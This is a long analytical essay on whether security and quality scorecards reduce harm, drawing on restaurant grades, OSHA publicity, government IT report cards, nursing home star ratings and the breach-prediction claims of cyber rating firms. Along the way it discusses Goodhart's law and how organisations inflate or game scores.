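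Good ratings can have the opposite effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of the first ratings of companies' social and environmental records, from the early 1990s. Firms that received a favourable rating went on to perform worse. The State Department official who fixed flaws only when his grade was below an A behaved similarly. A scorecard could therefore have little effect on the average organisation even if it gets the worst ones to improve, because some of the best may do less.

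The clearest evidence that publicity can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000. The releases went to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports that David Michaels, who then ran OSHA, hoped they would deter other companies in the same industry and area.

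Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off to test this. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If other workplaces improve more after fines just above the cut-off than after fines just below it, the publicity is the likely cause. Johnson found that other workplaces complied with the rules substantially better and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

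This result has two advantages over the spam experiments. The comparison around the cut-off is close to random assignment, and injuries are the harm that the rules are meant to prevent. But a press release about a serious violation identifies a particular failure that other employers can check for in their own workplaces, and a grade of C does not.

Publicity about workplace safety probably also works through a different channel from publicity about security. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers complied to avoid costly responses from the workers at risk of injury, who could, for example, demand higher pay or organise. The American Economic Association's summary of the study notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect. In a data breach, the people harmed are often customers, who rarely know which company lost their data and may have no way to leave.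 The people whose files Equifax held, for example, had not chosen Equifax as a worker chooses an employer. Publicity about poor security may therefore have a comparable effect only if a large customer, an insurer or a regulator acts on it.

### Letter grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County began requiring inspectors to issue hygiene grades for display in restaurants in January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Inspectors start from 100 points and deduct some for each violation, taking off more for more serious ones. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the displayed card shows the score instead of a letter.

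Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied restaurant inspection grades in Los Angeles County. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times, so they could compare restaurants that had to post their grade with those that didn't yet have to. They reported that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades, with revenue rising at restaurants with an A but not at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and estimated that grading had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%.

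This last finding made restaurant grades a standard example of disclosure that works, because the grades seemed to have reduced harm as well as changed behaviour. Tang and colleagues cite the finding to support their own spam rankings.

The finding did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They extended the hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the southern part of the state before Los Angeles introduced grades. When the outbreak ended, illness fell more there than in the rest of California, and under the original method this fall looked like an effect of the grades.

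Suppose a county normally has 100 admissions a year and an outbreak raises this to 125. When the outbreak ends, admissions return to 100, a fall of 20%. If admissions in the rest of the state stay level, anything the county introduced in the meantime will seem to have cut illness by a fifth, even if it had no effect.

The researchers then applied the same method to other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect. This is strong evidence against the 20% estimate, because a method that detects a benefit where grading didn't change can't show that grading worked elsewhere. It doesn't prove that grading had no effect on illness. Many people with food poisoning never go to hospital, and many who do ate the food at home, so a small benefit would be hard to detect.

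The rise in inspection scores is a sounder finding, but higher scores may not mean cleaner kitchens. Before 1998, few people would see a restaurant's score of 89. Afterwards, the restaurant could miss an A in its window by that one point, and the inspector had to give the score with the owner in the room. Some inspectors would probably overlook a minor violation. Jin and Leslie's hospital data had seemed to show that leniency couldn't explain the whole improvement. Without that result, the case that hygiene improved is also weaker.

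### Inspectors who disagree

In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places, focusing mainly on San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade.

New York gave a wider mix of grades, but with little consistency. The city adds points for violations, and a restaurant with 13 or fewer gets an A, while one with 14 gets a B. Scores cluster at or just below 13, and far fewer restaurants score 14. Ordinary differences in cleanliness would not produce such a gap, so inspectors must sometimes have had the letter grade in mind when they counted violations. Ho also found that a restaurant's score was a poor predictor of its score at the next inspection. Inconsistent inspectors are a more likely reason for this than large changes in kitchens from month to month.

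A restaurant in New York that misses an A gets a second inspection before its grade becomes final. Suppose a restaurant's condition deserves 15 points, a B, but inspectors' scores vary around that figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. It has about a 38% chance of an A at the first inspection. A second chance raises this to 62%, even if the restaurant's condition hasn't changed. The rule is fair to restaurants that had a bad day, but it also produces extra As because inspectors score inconsistently.

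Repeat inspections also take time. According to Ho, New York's system moved inspectors away from more dangerous restaurants to settle disputes over grades. He found no discernible reduction in illness after the city introduced letter grades in 2010.

An administrator's presence doesn't affect whether a scanner reports a missing patch, but people still decide whether to grant an exception or accept that a finding is false. Those decisions can also cluster at the boundary between two grades. A designer could check for this as Ho did, by counting the organisations just on either side of the boundary.

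### Grading the government

The US House of Representatives produced the report cards that embarrassed the State Department. A subcommittee issued the first computer-security grades in 2000, before the 2002 security law made the grading more regular. The government as a whole started with a D-, got an F in each of the next two years, and then rose slowly to a C for 2007.

Congressional staff based these grades on annual reports that agencies and their inspectors general wrote under the law, not on scans. An agency earned points for measures that can help security, such as keeping an inventory of its systems, completing formal security assessments of them, training its employees and testing its emergency plans.

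The usual complaint was that the grades rewarded paperwork. An agency could raise its grade by paying contractors to complete its missing assessments, even if the flaws they listed remained unfixed. The State Department objected to its three-year binders for this reason. State had an obvious interest in discrediting a system that gave it Fs, but others also had evidence for the complaint. For 2007, the year of the C grade, GAO reported that 20 of 24 major agencies still had significant weaknesses in their security controls. The grades had risen, but most agencies' own reports still described serious problems.

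The report cards had at least one large effect on behaviour, since they led the State Department to build iPost. This effect came through the management channel and didn't depend on whether the F accurately measured risk.

In November 2015 the House oversight committee began a broader scorecard under the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act, or FITARA, which had given agencies' chief information officers more control over technology spending. The first edition graded 24 agencies on how they managed technology, including savings from closing data centres, delivering software in small steps, and reporting which projects were at risk. Overall, two agencies got Bs, five Cs, fourteen Ds and three Fs. In August 2020 every agency had a C or better for the first time. By then the committee had added subjects including cybersecurity, for which it drew on the inspectors general's yearly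 reviews.

Without a control group of ungraded agencies, we can't tell how much the scorecard contributed to the rise. Regular public hearings probably helped, because a chief information officer who must explain a D to members of Congress has a reason to ask for money and staff beforehand. Closing a data centre, unlike filing a plan to close one, is also a real change. But an agency could raise some of its marks by changing what it reported. The first scorecard gave credit for rating more projects as risky, on the reasonable assumption that agencies had been hiding problems. This rewards honesty at first, but a higher mark may later mean only that officials have learned which answer scores well.

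An agency's overall FITARA grade is a weak measure of its security, because it averages a security mark with several for spending and management. An agency could raise its grade from a C to a B by saving money on software licences while its exposure to attack stayed the same.

### Who should see the grade

Publishing a security grade creates a risk that restaurant and workplace grades don't, because attackers can read it too. The Department of Homeland Security kept agencies' AWARE scores private partly for this reason. Some evidence supports this concern. Tang and colleagues cite research by Arora and others which found that software makers respond quickly when somebody publishes a flaw in their product, but attacks also become more frequent.

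That research concerns detailed information about flaws, though, and a letter grade reveals much less. A report that Equifax's dispute portal ran a faulty version of Struts would have shown attackers how to get in, which an F grade would not. Even that report might have added little, since attackers found the portal by scanning two days after the public warning. Attackers can observe anything that a rating firm can observe from the internet, usually with little effort.

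Internal scans are different because a list of unpatched machines inside the State Department's network would save an intruder days of searching that might expose him. Publishing such a list would be reckless. Whether to publish a letter grade based on it is harder to decide, because the grade could still suggest which embassy is least likely to notice a break-in.

None of the experiments measured whether published rankings attracted attackers. In the American experiment, spam fell among the heavy spammers whose results were public, which is mildly reassuring because new infections would have tended to raise it. But quiet theft of customer records would not have shown up in the spam counts.

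Public grades also give organisations a stronger reason to fight the measurement. Some of the networks on SpamRankings.net tried to have their names removed, and New York restaurants can contest their violations before a tribunal. Some of these objections are right, and answering them improves the data, but others only take time away from inspections.

A private grade avoids these problems, but it depends on somebody inside the organisation acting on it. State's grades went to managers who could apply pressure, whereas the companies in the spam experiments got an unsolicited email from strangers, which may have reached a technician with no budget. A private grade sent to a chief executive or an insurer reaches someone with the power to press for changes, so those emails don't show that private grades in general don't work.

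A scorer can also publish in stages. It could immediately send the organisation the full list of findings and give the grade to the organisation's managers or regulator, then publish the grade only after the organisation has had time to make repairs. The organisation would still face most of the threat to its reputation, but attackers would get little information that is both detailed and current. The right delay depends on the flaw. Three months might be reasonable for a weak mail setting, but attackers would have finished exploiting a flaw like the one in Struts long before the grade appeared.

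## How scores improve without risk falling

A score can improve while the risk stays the same, even if nobody cheats. Staff have limited time, and they can tell from the score which parts of their work other people will notice. A patch can improve a vulnerability score within days. Network segmentation, dividing a network so that an intruder on one machine can't reach the others, often doesn't affect the score. Yet it might have kept the Equifax attackers out of the 48 databases that had nothing to do with the dispute portal.

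### Two tasks and one reward

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many jobs pay a fixed wage when bonuses ought to make people work harder. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. In the model, the critics can be right, because rewarding one task changes what people work on as well as how hard they work.

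The same argument applies to a security team with two tasks. Suppose the team spends p days a month on patching and s days on segmentation, and that a day of segmentation does three times as much good:

security = p + 3s

The team gets some satisfaction from both kinds of work, and each extra day is more tiring than the last. It chooses p and s to make this as large as possible:

(6 + r)p + 6s − (p² + s² + ps) / 2

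The 6 is the satisfaction from a day of either task, and r is the extra reward from the better score that a day of patching brings. The last term is the effort the work takes. It includes ps because the same people do both tasks, so a day spent on one makes a day on the other harder to find. The team's best choice is p = 4 + 4r/3 and s = 4 − 2r/3, as long as s is not negative.

| Reward for patching (r) | Days patching | Days on segmentation | Total days | Security |
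|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With the strongest reward, the team works 50% more and patches three times as much, but security falls by a quarter. At that point the team has no segmentation left to give up, so a larger reward would raise security again, but the team would have to patch for 16 days a month to return security to its starting level.

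In this example, each extra day of patching displaces half a day of segmentation, so the reward lowers security only if a day of segmentation is worth more than two days of patching. If a day of segmentation were worth one and a half days of patching, a reward of 3 would raise security from 10 to 11. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's general condition, rewarding the measured task likewise does harm when the extra work on that task adds less benefit than the work it displaces would have.

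A reward for patching is also safe if patching and network segmentation don't compete for the same people, and better still if one makes the other easier. For example, a team that lists all its machines in order to patch them will find it easier to segment the network. The reward also can't displace segmentation in an organisation that wasn't doing any. The model assumes that people do some useful work without a reward, which is probably true of most security teams but not all.

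Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful he is. If a careless job is worthless and the builder can freely shift effort between speed and care, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality. The equivalent in security would be to stop grading. As a less drastic remedy, they suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and giving strong incentives only to the first. A company could judge its patching team by the score and leave network design to people whose pay doesn't depend on it.

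### Four Goodhart effects

Economists and computer scientists often call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when somebody optimises the proxy, and they distinguish four variants.

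The regressional variant arises because every score contains some error, and choosing the best score also favors errors that raise scores. Suppose suppliers' true security and the errors in their scores follow bell curves with the same spread. A buyer who picks a supplier that scored 20 points above average should expect its true security to be 10 points above average. The buyer still does better than by choosing at random. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

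How much scoring errors matter depends on their distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that errors that follow a bell curve have only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in true quality, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower quality. Vulnerability scores may well have errors of this kind, because a scanner that can't log in to a network's machines will miss most of their flaws. The reports listing the fewest vulnerabilities could then come mainly from failed scans.

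In the extremal variant, the score tracks risk well over its usual range but not at the extremes. A company that cuts its open flaws from 5,000 to 500 has probably removed many ways for attackers to get in. Going from 50 to none may reduce risk very little, because by then most of the danger comes from stolen passwords and undiscovered flaws. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

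In the causal variant, someone who relies on the score intervenes and changes what it means. SecurityScorecard treats outdated browsers as a warning sign largely because careless companies tend to have them. If a company's head office started updating every browser remotely, the updates would do some good, but nobody could tell from browser versions which branches were careless about everything else.

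In the adversarial variant, the graded party has aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes. An office graded on the number of flaws it fixes each month could similarly raise its score by installing old software and then updating it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. This seems right for scorecards, since nearly every deliberate trick counts as adversarial and the tricks need different remedies.

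### Moves that lower a vulnerability score

In the table below, "possible" means that the move would improve the score on a typical scorecard, but the audits and experiments described so far did not show an organisation making it on purpose.

| Move | Why the score improves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fix many easy flaws before one dangerous flaw | Easy flaws give more points per hour of work | Possible in security. Polluters with poor ratings improved most where it was cheap |
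| Stop fixing once the grade is good | It doesn't improve, but the grade stays high | Documented. One State Department official told auditors he worked this way |
| Shrink the scan | Unscanned machines add few points or none | Possible. State's scans missed many machines, apparently for technical reasons |
| Reclassify a flaw as less severe | The flaw gets a lower weight | Possible. Software maintainers rate flaws lower than Anthropic's model does, but may be right |
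| Dispute ownership of a machine | Its flaws move to someone else or disappear | Documented that networks in the spam rankings asked for removal. Bad faith is only possible |
| Hide systems from outside scanners | The rating firm can't see the flaws | Possible |
| Discourage or omit reports | Problems never enter the count | Documented for omitted reports in nursing homes, possible in security |

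An administrator can improve a score honestly by fixing the easy flaws first. Suppose she has ten hours. She can fix thirty flaws with a CVSS score of 4, at twenty minutes each, or one flaw with a score of 10 on an old server, which takes all ten hours. If the scorecard adds up CVSS scores, the easy flaws are worth 120 points and the dangerous one 10. Even under the State Department's cubing rule, the easy flaws are worth 19.2 points and the dangerous one 10.

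If a rating firm always scans from the same addresses, a company can improve its rating by setting its firewall to block only those addresses. The vulnerable server disappears from the company's rating, but an attacker can still reach it. Moving the server behind a VPN improves the rating by the same amount and also makes the server harder to attack. The rating firm can tell these cases apart only by scanning from an address that the company doesn't recognise.

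Several of these moves can also be honest, such as disputing a server that belongs to someone else, or the State Department's curving and exceptions. Researchers need a second source of information about the same organisations to measure gaming, and one is rarely available for computer security.

### Nursing homes that report on themselves

Researchers do have such a source for American nursing homes. At a congressional hearing in 2007, Senator Ron Wyden asked why it was easier to shop for a washing machine than to choose a nursing home. In December 2008 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of nursing home care, began rating each home from one to five stars.

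*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) describes how CMS rated nursing homes. Government-certified inspectors visited each home, and their findings determined its starting number of stars. The home itself reported its staffing and a set of quality measures, and CMS gave it separate stars for each. Five stars for either one added a star to the overall rating, and one star for either took a star away. A home that inspectors considered average, with three stars, could therefore reach five through the figures it reported itself.

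In California, homes with three stars averaged a profit of $10.44 per patient per day, while homes with five averaged $16.88. For a home with 100 patients, that is a difference of about $235,000 a year. Good homes may be more profitable for other reasons, so gaining two stars would not necessarily add that much, but owners had an obvious financial reason to want a higher rating.

Between 2009 and 2013, the proportion of nursing homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40% to 60%, and the proportion with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%. The distribution of inspection stars didn't change, but this is weak evidence that scores rose without risk falling. CMS awards inspection stars largely by ranking homes against others in the same state, so their distribution can stay the same even if every home improves.

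Han and colleagues had better evidence from 1,219 Californian homes. They reasoned that if a home's reports were accurate, its self-reported stars should agree with its inspection stars. The correlation within the same year was only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between self-reported stars and the next year's inspection was slightly negative, at −0.094. These figures don't prove dishonesty, since a home can have plenty of nurses and still fail an inspection for other reasons.

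The researchers then used patients' complaints to California's health department as a check. Homes with the same overall rating but different inspection stars had significantly different numbers of complaints, while homes with the same inspection stars had similar numbers whatever their overall rating. The main exception was among homes with four inspection stars, where those that had gained a fifth star in their overall rating differed significantly from the rest. In general, the stars that homes earned through their own reports had almost no relation to complaints. But CMS had already considered some of these complaints in its ratings, so the check was not fully independent and may have favoured the inspectors.

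To estimate how many homes inflated their reports, the researchers first assumed that 1,345 yearly records were honest. In these records, the home's overall rating had not risen after self-reporting, and its complaints were below the median for homes with similar reports. The researchers used them to calculate how a home's stars normally depended on its size, ownership and other characteristics, and then predicted the highest rating that each of the other 3,033 records could plausibly have. If the actual rating was higher, they classed the home as a likely inflator.

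An early version of *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) found 184 likely inflators, or 6% of the suspect records, using the stricter of two statistical margins. The looser margin gave 12.5%. The published version puts the range at 6% to 8.5%. These percentages are shares of the suspect records, not of all homes. The 184 records are about 4% of the total.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The "honest" group contains no homes that gained stars by self-reporting, so a model based on it may flag a real improvement as suspicious. It will also miss homes that inflate their ratings only to a plausible level. The researchers never directly observed a false report. They found that larger homes, for-profit homes and those with the most to gain were more likely to be inflators, which fits a financial motive. Yaraghi said in UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating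 Their Medicare Ratings* (2017) that a relatively small number of homes seemed to be inflating their scores.

### Payroll records and hospital bills

CMS began to tighten the system in late 2014, with more targeted inspections and additional quality measures. The biggest change came in April 2018, when it started to calculate staffing stars from homes' payroll data instead of their old staffing reports. CMS (2018) explained that a home that missed the deadline or failed an audit because of significant inaccuracies would get one star for staffing, which would also lower its overall rating by one star for a quarter.

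The effects were visible within months. KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked* reports that 1,387 of the country's 15,616 homes, about 9%, had the lowest staffing rating that July because they had gone too many days without a registered nurse or had not supplied data the government could verify. Some of these homes were probably short of nurses and others probably had poor records, so the figure doesn't show how many had been inflating their staffing numbers.

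Nursing homes still supply the payroll data. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) found that 7% of homes reported at least 30 days in 2018 with staffing below a federal requirement, and another 7% reported 16 to 29 such days. Families couldn't see those days in the star ratings, which used a quarterly average.

Quality measures were harder to fix. In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the inspector general compared homes' reports with hospitals' bills to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Investigators found 42,864 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 that caused a major injury and sent a resident to hospital, then checked whether the home had recorded each one in the assessments that CMS uses to calculate public fall rates. Slides from LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for nursing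 home residents, describe the method.

Homes had failed to report 43% of the falls. LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) adds that for-profit homes, large homes and chain homes had the highest rates of under-reporting, and that the share of unreported falls ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. The Washington Times (2025) describes a five-star home that claimed a fall rate of 1.3%, below the national average of 3.4%, after leaving falls out of its reports.

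Omissions on this scale can reverse a ranking. If one home has ten serious falls and reports them all, while a second of the same size has sixteen and reports only eight, the second looks safer. The inspector general notes that homes may have a reason not to report events that lower their scores. The study doesn't show how many omissions were deliberate, and some may have resulted from poor record-keeping. For instance, homes were less likely to report falls by short-stay residents, whom staff may have known less well.

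CMS accepted the inspector general's recommendations to train staff better, look for suspicious patterns in the data and seek other sources of information. It had already begun to do this with a measure of how often long-stay residents go to hospital, which it planned to add to its star ratings in spring 2019.

### Which fix raises the score?

Companies with a poor security rating usually want to know which repair would improve it most. A rating firm could calculate this exactly, but exact answers would reveal its secret formula. If a score were a weighted sum of 40 checks, a customer could work out all 40 weights by asking for the current score and then for the score with each check changed in turn. The customer could use the weights to plan repairs, but a less honest customer would look for the easiest ways to raise its score.

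Hanad and colleagues tried to solve this dilemma by training a second model to imitate the secret formula. Customers could query the imitation for approximate answers. The researchers used only the email security checks from one commercial platform's records. After removing duplicates from 375,408 records, they had 5,188 different configurations, each with the results of up to 40 checks and the resulting score from 0 to 100.

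Since not every check applies to every company, the researchers gave the model data on which checks applied as well as their results, which nearly halved its average error, from 1.46 points to 0.78. When they hid more of the checks, the predictions abruptly became unstable. Only about 2% of predictions moved by more than two points with the 22 most widely applicable checks visible, but 69% did with 18 visible. The researchers therefore trained another model to flag predictions that were likely to be unstable.

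Predicting the effect of a repair was much harder than predicting a current score. For SPF, a setting that lists which servers may send a company's email, the model predicted an average gain of 10.1 points, but its average error was 15 points. Its SPF predictions were therefore nearly useless, though the test included only eight configurations. For DMARC, which specifies how other mail servers should handle forged messages, it predicted an average gain of 9.7 points across 51 configurations, with an error of 8.2. Excluding the 23% of DMARC predictions that the warning model flagged as unstable reduced the error to 6.9.

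The warnings caught some serious mistakes. In three examples, the model predicted that installing DMARC would slightly lower the score, but the reference data implied a gain of 25 points. A company that trusted those predictions would have had a reason not to install a useful protection.

Hanad and colleagues didn't test whether customers could reconstruct the formula from the imitation's answers. This gap is important because a more accurate imitation reveals more about the formula. A copy accurate to within a point would be good enough for most people who wanted to game the rating. The platform could limit the number of questions or round the answers, but honest customers would also get less help. Even a perfect prediction would only identify the repair that adds the most points, which may not be the one that makes the company hardest to attack.

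### Four countermeasures

Random audits work only if the auditor samples from a list that the organisation can't edit. Suppose a company hides 10% of its machines from its scanner. An auditor who picks 30 machines at random from purchase records has about a 96% chance of picking at least one hidden machine. The chance is zero if the auditor picks from the company's own inventory and the company has removed the hidden machines from it.

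The penalty also has to outweigh the gain, and under the star ratings it may have been too small. On Han and colleagues' profit figures, a home that deserves four stars and gets a fifth by exaggerating its staffing gains $3.63 per patient per day. If an audit catches the home, it has three stars for a quarter instead of four, which costs it $2.81 per patient per day. To make cheating unprofitable, auditors would have to catch more than 56% of cheats in any given quarter. This assumes that profits follow stars exactly, and it ignores fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, so the real deterrent was probably stronger.

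Hidden or rotating checks are useful against selective repairs. If an office knows which 20 of 40 settings count, it can fix only those and get a perfect score. If the scorer instead picks 20 at random after the month ends, the same office should expect 50%. But random selection also makes honest offices' scores noisier. An office with 30 of the 40 settings right would average 75%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so its letter grade could change from month to month even if its settings didn't. Concealing a check also means not warning the office about the problem, which would be irresponsible for a dangerous flaw. A better compromise is to report every finding but keep the weights secret, as rating firms largely do.

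Neither kind of secrecy stops an organisation from hiding machines, since a hidden machine avoids every check.

Adding a second measure helps if it covers the neglected task. If the security team in the example received the same reward of 3 for segmentation as for patching, it would spend six days on each. Security would rise to 24, compared with 16 without rewards and 14 with a reward for patching alone. Segmentation is harder to measure than patching, but an organisation could hire testers to break into one machine and count how many others they can reach from it.

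Additional measures are less useful when they come from the same source. The nursing home ratings had three parts from the start, but homes supplied the information for two, staffing and quality. Both figures could be wrong for the same reason, so agreement between them would have proved little. Payroll records were an improvement because a false entry is harder to make and easier to audit. Hospital bills are better still for counting falls, because the nursing home doesn't write them.

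The inspector general's study was an outcome check, meaning it compared the reports with the harm they are supposed to reflect. It was feasible because serious falls are common and a hospital bills Medicare for each one. Breaches are much rarer, and no insurer receives a bill for every one. Hiring attackers to test a random sample of organisations each year would provide more data, but it would be expensive and would measure only the attacks they tried. Outcome checks also stop working if they depend on the graded organisation's honesty, because a company that loses points for every breach it reports has a reason to report fewer.

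### When an imperfect target is better than none

Organisations would not necessarily be safer without scores. In the security team example, the reward did harm because a day of patching added only a third as much security as a day of segmentation. That ratio is plausible if the score counts every known flaw, since attackers use very few of them. If the score counted only the flaws that attackers are using, a day of patching might add 4 to security instead of 1. The same reward would then raise security from 28 to 38, even though segmentation would still fall from four days to two.

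The case for a score depends heavily on what it counts. When the State Department put a special penalty on the flaw used in the attacks on Google, the work that counted toward the score was also the urgent work for a few days. Scoring against a list of exploited flaws achieves this more routinely. It is also harder to game by doing the easy fixes first, because most of them aren't on the list. However, this kind of score still gives no credit for network segmentation.

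Nursing homes provide some evidence that pursuing stars can go together with real improvement. In *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026) studied homes owned by private equity firms, which buy companies to make them more profitable. The star system counted registered nurses in two of its staffing measures but treated licensed practical nurses, who have less training, the same as the cheaper nursing assistants. The private equity homes responded by increasing registered nursing by 17% of the average and cutting licensed practical nursing by 5%, compared with similar homes under other owners.

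This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, since the owners moved money towards the staff who earned the most stars. But the typical private equity home also increased its total spending on staff by about $45,000 more than comparable homes did, and other research has found that registered nurses substantially affect patients' health. These homes also improved more on health inspections, whose results they couldn't write themselves. The study compares owners who respond strongly to incentives with owners who respond less, so it doesn't show how the stars affected the average home. It does show that some owners seeking a better rating hired more of the nurses that patients needed, in the same years that other homes were probably inflating their reports.

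## Whether scores predict breaches and accidents

Some organisations will always game a score, but it can still be useful if it has what statisticians call predictive validity, meaning that organisations with bad scores later suffer more harm than those with good ones. For a security rating, the harm is usually a breach, and the obvious test is to sort companies by grade and count how many in each grade are breached. The result depends heavily on when the researcher records the grades, which breaches become known and which companies are compared.

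A test of whether scores predict breaches has to use scores from before the breach. Intruders often leave behind infected machines that send out traffic, and a rating firm that detects this traffic will lower the company's score. If a researcher uses this later score, low scores will correlate with breaches, but only because the breaches lowered the scores.

The researcher also has to control for size and industry. A company with 10,000 computers has more flaws for a scanner to find, and more ways in for an attacker, than a company with 50. Raw counts would therefore correlate with breaches even if no attacker had ever used one of the counted flaws. Industry matters partly because some industries have to report more breaches than others. American hospitals must by law report many breaches that a manufacturer could keep quiet. If hospitals also tend to run old software, old software will seem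 to predict breaches partly because hospitals report more of them.

### Breaches that nobody reports

No researcher has a complete list of breaches, since some companies never notice theirs and others have no duty to disclose them. Missing breaches don't always spoil a comparison between grades, because what matters is whether they are missing equally:

observed ratio = true ratio × (share of F-graded firms' breaches that become public ÷ the same share for A-graded firms)

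If half of all breaches become public among both A-graded and F-graded firms, the two shares cancel and the ratio of breach rates is correct. But suppose F-graded firms suffer breaches five times as often as A-graded firms and are also worse at noticing them, so that 40% of their breaches become public, compared with 80% for A-graded firms. The researcher will see only a 2.5-fold difference. If the F-graded firms are instead mostly hospitals with a duty to report, the shares could be reversed, and the researcher would see a tenfold difference. Both errors are plausible, and in both cases the estimated yearly probability of a breach will be too low.

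### The rating firms' own tests

Buyers of ratings usually see figures from the firms that sell the ratings. BitSight compared the ratings of 27,458 companies in 22 industries with 2,671 publicly disclosed breaches over two years. It also publicises results from Verisk and Advisen, two companies that sell data to insurers, and from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Sohval describes the equivalent test at SecurityScorecard.

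| Test by | Ratings from | Breach records from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitSight | BitSight | Public disclosures | Companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have a breach as those rated 700 or higher |
| Verisk | BitSight | Not stated | Breach probability under 1% at 700 or higher, nearly 3% below 500 |
| Advisen | BitSight | Not stated | Companies graded B or lower for botnet infections were more than twice as likely to have a breach |
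| Marsh McLennan | BitSight | Marsh McLennan | The rating and 13 of its component measures correlated with incidents |
| SecurityScorecard | SecurityScorecard | Public and commercial databases, US health department, state attorneys general | F-graded organisations were 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as A-graded ones |

All five results are in the same direction, which is some evidence that ratings contain real information. The sizes of the effects are harder to trust. BitSight's test had nearly ten breaches for every hundred companies over the two years, while Verisk put the probability below 3% even for badly rated companies, so the two must have used very different companies, periods or definitions of a breach. BitSight also doesn't say whether each rating came before the breach, or whether it adjusted for company size and industry.

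An advantage of Marsh McLennan's test is that the incident records did not come from the rating firm. As an insurance broker, Marsh McLennan learns of incidents through its clients' claims, probably including some that never become public. It compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that had not. However, BitSight's summary lists which measures correlated with incidents but not how strongly, and in a sample of thousands even a weak correlation can be statistically significant.

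SecurityScorecard gives much more detail, so its 13.8 is easier to check. The firm calculated that ratio from the same breaches it used to set the weights of its formula, and Sohval describes no test on other breaches. A formula nearly always fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data. Because there were only about 200 weights and more than 33,000 organisations, this probably inflated the result only modestly. Sohval also reports that the new formula improved the ratio by 79%, which implies a ratio of about 7.7 for the old one. Some of that gain may come from the fitting.

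A bigger worry is that the firm may have taken some of its measurements after the intrusions began. The start dates of most intrusions weren't known exactly, so the firm estimated each one by counting back 90 days, the median time to discovery, from the midpoint of the reported breach. It then averaged the organisation's measurements from four weeks before the estimated date to four weeks after it. Where discovery took much longer than 90 days, the intruders may have been inside for the whole eight weeks. This matters because the measurements include hacker chatter and leaked information, which a breach can itself produce.

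The comparison group may have had unusually good scores. SecurityScorecard drew it from companies that other organisations follow on its platform, and a company has a reason to improve its score when customers are watching it. The two groups had the same spread of sizes, but Sohval doesn't mention matching them by industry. One source of breach reports was the US Department of Health and Human Services, so healthcare may be overrepresented among the breached organisations.

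The figure of 13.8 could be too low because of how Sohval calculated it. For each grade, he divides the number of breached organisations in his sample by the total number with that grade, then compares the result with the one for grade A. If he used the same groups that set the weights, half the sample had suffered a breach, far more than in reality. Suppose that 69 of every 100 F-graded organisations in such a sample had suffered a breach and 5 of every 100 A-graded ones, a ratio of 13.8. If each unbreached organisation in the sample stood for a hundred outside it, the real rates would be 69 in 3,169 and 5 in 9,505, or about 2.2% and 0.05%, a 41-fold difference. The other choices probably push the figure up, and the published account doesn't show which errors are larger.

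### What a 13.8-fold risk means for one supplier

Even if the ratio is right, most F-graded companies may still avoid a breach in a given year. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of A-graded companies have a breach that year. If F-graded companies have 13.8 times the risk, 13.8% of them will have one and about 86% will not.

A buyer with 900 A-graded suppliers and 100 F-graded ones should then expect about 23 breaches in a year, 14 among the F-graded firms and nine among the A-graded. Dropping every F-graded supplier would avoid 14 of the 23 expected breaches, but the buyer would also lose 86 suppliers that would not have been breached that year.

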